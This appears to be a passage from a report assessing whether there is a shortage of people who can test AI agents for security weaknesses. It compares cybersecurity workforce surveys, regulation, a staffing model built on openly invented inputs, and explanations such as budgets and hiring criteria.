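ISC2, a professional association that certifies security staff, used to publish the best-known estimate of the shortage. According to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024), ISC2 put the world's cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million in its 2024 study and the number needed at 10.2 million, which leaves a gap of about 4.7 million. ISC2 calculated the need from what participants said their organisations required. The gap can therefore be larger than the number of vacancies, because organisations may need more people than they have the budget to hire.

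The latest edition of ISC2's workforce study, from December 2025, does not estimate the size of the workforce gap. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that participants in the last two studies considered critical skills a more important need than extra staff. Anyone quoting the earlier estimate of a gap of nearly five million is using a figure that ISC2 no longer updates.

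ISC2 (2025) reports that 95% of participants had at least one skill need and 59% had a critical or significant one. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, gives the sample as 16,029 people and splits the 59% into 23% with critical needs and 36% with significant ones. The 95% is unsurprising because few teams have every skill they could use. The 23% is a better guide to serious skills problems, though it covers all of cybersecurity.

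The SANS Institute and its certification body, GIAC, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller survey. SANS's announcement, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), argues that the problem is gaps in existing staff's knowledge rather than a shortage of staff. This conclusion may be right, but SANS has a financial interest in it because it sells courses that would fill those gaps.

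O'Reilly, which publishes technical books and online courses, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) reports that only 7% said they had no skills gap. Respondents most often wanted to get more out of the AI tools they already had, which a team could do without learning to test an agent.

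These results probably come from O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*. Its first question was whether cybersecurity was part of the respondent's job, which would admit people with very different duties. In O'Reilly's 2024 survey of more than 1,300 people, 33.9% reported a shortage of AI security skills, according to SecureWorld. The 93% reported two years later doesn't show that this shortage grew, because it covers skills gaps of any kind.

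Pentera, which sells automated security testing, asked 300 US security leaders what stood in the way of securing their AI systems. The most common answer was a lack of internal expertise, according to *AI is Everywhere, But CISOs are Still Securing It with Yesterday's Skills* (2026), an article by a Pentera employee in The Hacker News. ISACA, an association that sells certificates, surveyed European professionals about staffing and money for *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026).

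| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers worldwide | Any skill need in the team | 95% had at least one |
| Help Net Security, on O'Reilly's survey | 209 security professionals | Any skills gap | 7% had none |
| SANS Institute | About 1,000 respondents worldwide | The right skills to defend against today's threats | 60% of organisations lacked them |
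| ISACA | IT and cybersecurity professionals in Europe | Staffing and funding | 56% understaffed, 55% underfunded |
| The Hacker News, on Pentera's survey | 300 US security leaders | Main obstacles to securing AI systems | 50% named lack of expertise |

Broad questions produced the highest figures. About 95% of respondents agreed that their team lacked some skill, but only half named expertise as a main obstacle when offered other options. None of these results is about failed attempts to hire someone to test an agent, and most of the publishers would profit if readers decided they needed training.

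Another survey, SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026), reports that 61% of 536 practitioners use AI in red-team work, up from 33% in 2025. This figure includes people who use AI to attack systems of any kind, so it doesn't show how many people red-team AI itself. Someone who has a language model look for weak passwords on an ordinary network would count, even if the company had no agents.

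### Will laws and pledges create more work?

Rules may create some demand that doesn't yet show up in job advertisements. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both concern outside scrutiny of AI, and AB 1405 does this through a registry of auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

How much agent testing would follow depends on the details. An auditor doesn't have to attack anything to check whether a company keeps its written promises. A registry helps customers find auditors but doesn't oblige anyone to hire them. Evaluators embedded at a laboratory would mostly examine that laboratory's systems. They might find a weakness in the model behind the office agent, but they wouldn't discover that the company's ticket system mails copies to customers.

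A US executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary route. According to the consortium's report, developers of certain advanced models may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Testing within those 30 days would need experienced people at short notice, since nobody could train a new team in that time. It would also cover only a few models, not the thousands of products that companies build with them.

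The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. That would give trace analysts more to read. The consortium sees signs of a new occupation, the AI forensics expert, but they are faint so far. It found 197 postings in the G7 over twelve months for forensics jobs involving AI skills.

Regulation has probably increased demand for lawyers more than for testers so far. In CyberSN's data, governance, risk and compliance jobs grew from 9.4% of US cybersecurity postings in 2023 to 14.8% in 2026. Help Net Security reports that much of the gain came from privacy and cybersecurity attorneys, the only one of the ten largest job categories with more postings than in 2025. The SANS Institute announced that "regulatory hiring" rose from 40% to 95%, but that could include compliance officers as easily as technical staff. A rule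 would create much work for red-teamers only if it required technical tests of deployed agents.

### An illustration of staffing

The number of testers needed depends on how many systems companies test, how often they test them and how long each test takes:

testers = systems × tests per year × person-days per test ÷ working days per tester

If companies tested 5,000 agent systems twice a year, each test took 15 person-days, and each tester had 200 working days available a year, they would need 5,000 × 2 × 15 ÷ 200 = 750 testers. These inputs are all invented, and the table shows how much the answer changes with them.

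| Assumptions | Systems | Tests a year | Person-days per test | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5,000 | 2 | 15 | 750 |
| Automation halves the days | 5,000 | 2 | 7.5 | 375 |
| Automation halves the days and tests triple | 5,000 | 6 | 7.5 | 1,125 |
| Only one owner in five pays for tests | 1,000 | 2 | 15 | 150 |
| Ten times as many systems | 50,000 | 2 | 15 | 7,500 |

Automation can increase the number of testing jobs. If it halves the days each test takes, demand for testers still rises if the number of tests more than doubles. An increase that large is plausible, because every new model, tool or protocol revision can make old results unreliable, and cheaper tests would let companies repeat them more often. Automation may also save less time than this if people have to review its findings.

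Fifteen days is probably not excessive for a thorough test. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent 144 hours, or 18 eight-hour days, on writing attacks alone. At the same hourly rate, a 15-day test would cost about $16,700, and two a year would cost about $33,300. A bank might easily afford that, but a mid-sized company could decide that its office agent isn't worth the expense.

A shortage of one skill can also limit testing, even when there are enough testers in total. Suppose 3 of the 15 days per test go to trace analysis, which few people have learned. The starting case needs 10,000 tests a year, so trace analysis alone would take 30,000 days, or the full working time of 150 people. If only 100 people could do it, companies could complete about 6,700 of the 10,000 tests, however many penetration testers were available for the other work.

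### Is the problem really a lack of people?

Companies may not want to pay for more staff. More than half of ISACA's respondents described their organisations as underfunded, and ISC2's 2024 participants cited lack of budget as a cause of staff shortages. Computer Weekly's *Constrained budgets left security teams short-handed in 2025* (2025) interprets ISC2's later results the same way. But only 17% of security leaders in Pentera's survey named budget as a main obstacle.

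These answers can be reconciled, because Pentera asked only about AI systems, which are currently easy to get money for. The money may also go to software rather than staff. Of the 8,000 security leaders Cisco surveyed, 36% said they would invest in AI-powered defence over the next two years, and 25% said they would invest in people. A company that prefers to spend on software could have a generous AI budget and still have nobody to test its agents.

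Many companies may also see no reason to test. In O'Reilly's survey, only 11% of respondents were worried about prompt injection, although the main worry about agents was excessive permissions, which make an injection more damaging. ISACA found that 71% of organisations had never held an exercise for an incident involving AI, and only 3% had mature written procedures for one. Organisations that haven't practised responding to an AI failure are unlikely to have hired a red team to test their AI. If a serious attack changed people's minds, demand could rise quickly and create a shortage of testers.

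Employers who hire poorly would complain of a shortage even if suitable candidates existed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026), ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, says that a bank and a hospital still describe the same AI security jobs very differently and that hiring needs in the field are uncertain. ISC2's new coalition aims to have its first employer toolkits ready by spring 2027. ISC2 has an interest in how employers define these jobs because it is preparing its own AI security certificate, but Beale's statement that hiring needs are uncertain is more convincing than a precise shortage figure would be.

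Employers also want experienced people but give few people the chance to gain that experience. The consortium found that G7 cybersecurity postings with senior titles grew by 65.0% in a year, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%. Only 0.7% of all postings have junior titles, though beginners have more openings than that because most postings have neither kind of title. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, says turnover among top executives can also stall security hiring, because a new chief executive or finance director may put open posts on hold. She was explaining a fall in advertisements for security leaders, but the same freeze could stop a company from hiring testers.

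Retraining penetration testers looks like the quickest way to get new testers. They already have many of the skills, and the fall in job advertisements for them suggests that some may be open to new work. OffSec's course in AI red-teaming has up to 100 hours of material, or about 12 working days. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine claims that security certificates take 12 to 18 months and may be out of date by the time someone starts work. That may be true for beginners, but it exaggerates the delay for penetration testers.

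The same article cites a SANS and GIAC finding that nearly 60% of organisations consider lack of time the main barrier to training. An understaffed team can struggle to release someone from normal work for twelve days, even if the employer pays for the course. After the course, new testers would also need practice on realistic agents, and no survey shows how long they take to become competent.

Several training providers attribute the shortage to a lack of skills. In the *2026 State of Tech Talent Report*, Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen (2026) describe a skills crisis with "an upskilling answer". They report understaffing at 47% for AI and 40% for cybersecurity, so the organisations they surveyed lack people as well as skills. The Linux Foundation, which published the report, sells training.

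Cisco has retrained security staff, although for a different job. eSecurityPlanet's *Cisco Report Shows How AI Agents Are Changing Cybersecurity Jobs* describes about 80 of the company's security professionals who used to carry out tests themselves and now operate AI agents that find vulnerabilities in other systems. They have probably learned a lot about how agents fail, and some could move on to attacking the office agent, but Cisco's example doesn't show how many have.

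Finally, there may be enough experts in total but too few outside a small number of organisations. Much of the detailed work cited in this report comes from large technology companies, government institutes and a few specialist organisations such as METR, Gray Swan and Irregular. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few experts disproportionately influenced their competition's results. This is weak evidence of concentration, because organisations that publish their work are easier to find than consultants who write confidential reports. If expertise is concentrated, a laboratory could assemble a strong team within days while the owner of the office agent waited months for a specialist.

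Testing firms could help separate these explanations by publishing how long customers wait for an agent test, how many drop the idea after seeing the price, and how many applicants for testing jobs pass a practical trial. Long waits among customers willing to pay would suggest a shortage of testers, while short waits and many abandoned enquiries would suggest tight budgets. If plenty of applicants passed the trial but employers rejected them for lacking a certificate or five years' experience, the problem would be hiring criteria.

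The evidence so far points more to existing security staff lacking particular skills than to a general shortage of people. It doesn't establish whether there are too few agent testers. The small number of AI security postings and the low concern about prompt injection suggest that most companies haven't yet tried to hire a tester, so they can't know how hard it would be to find one.
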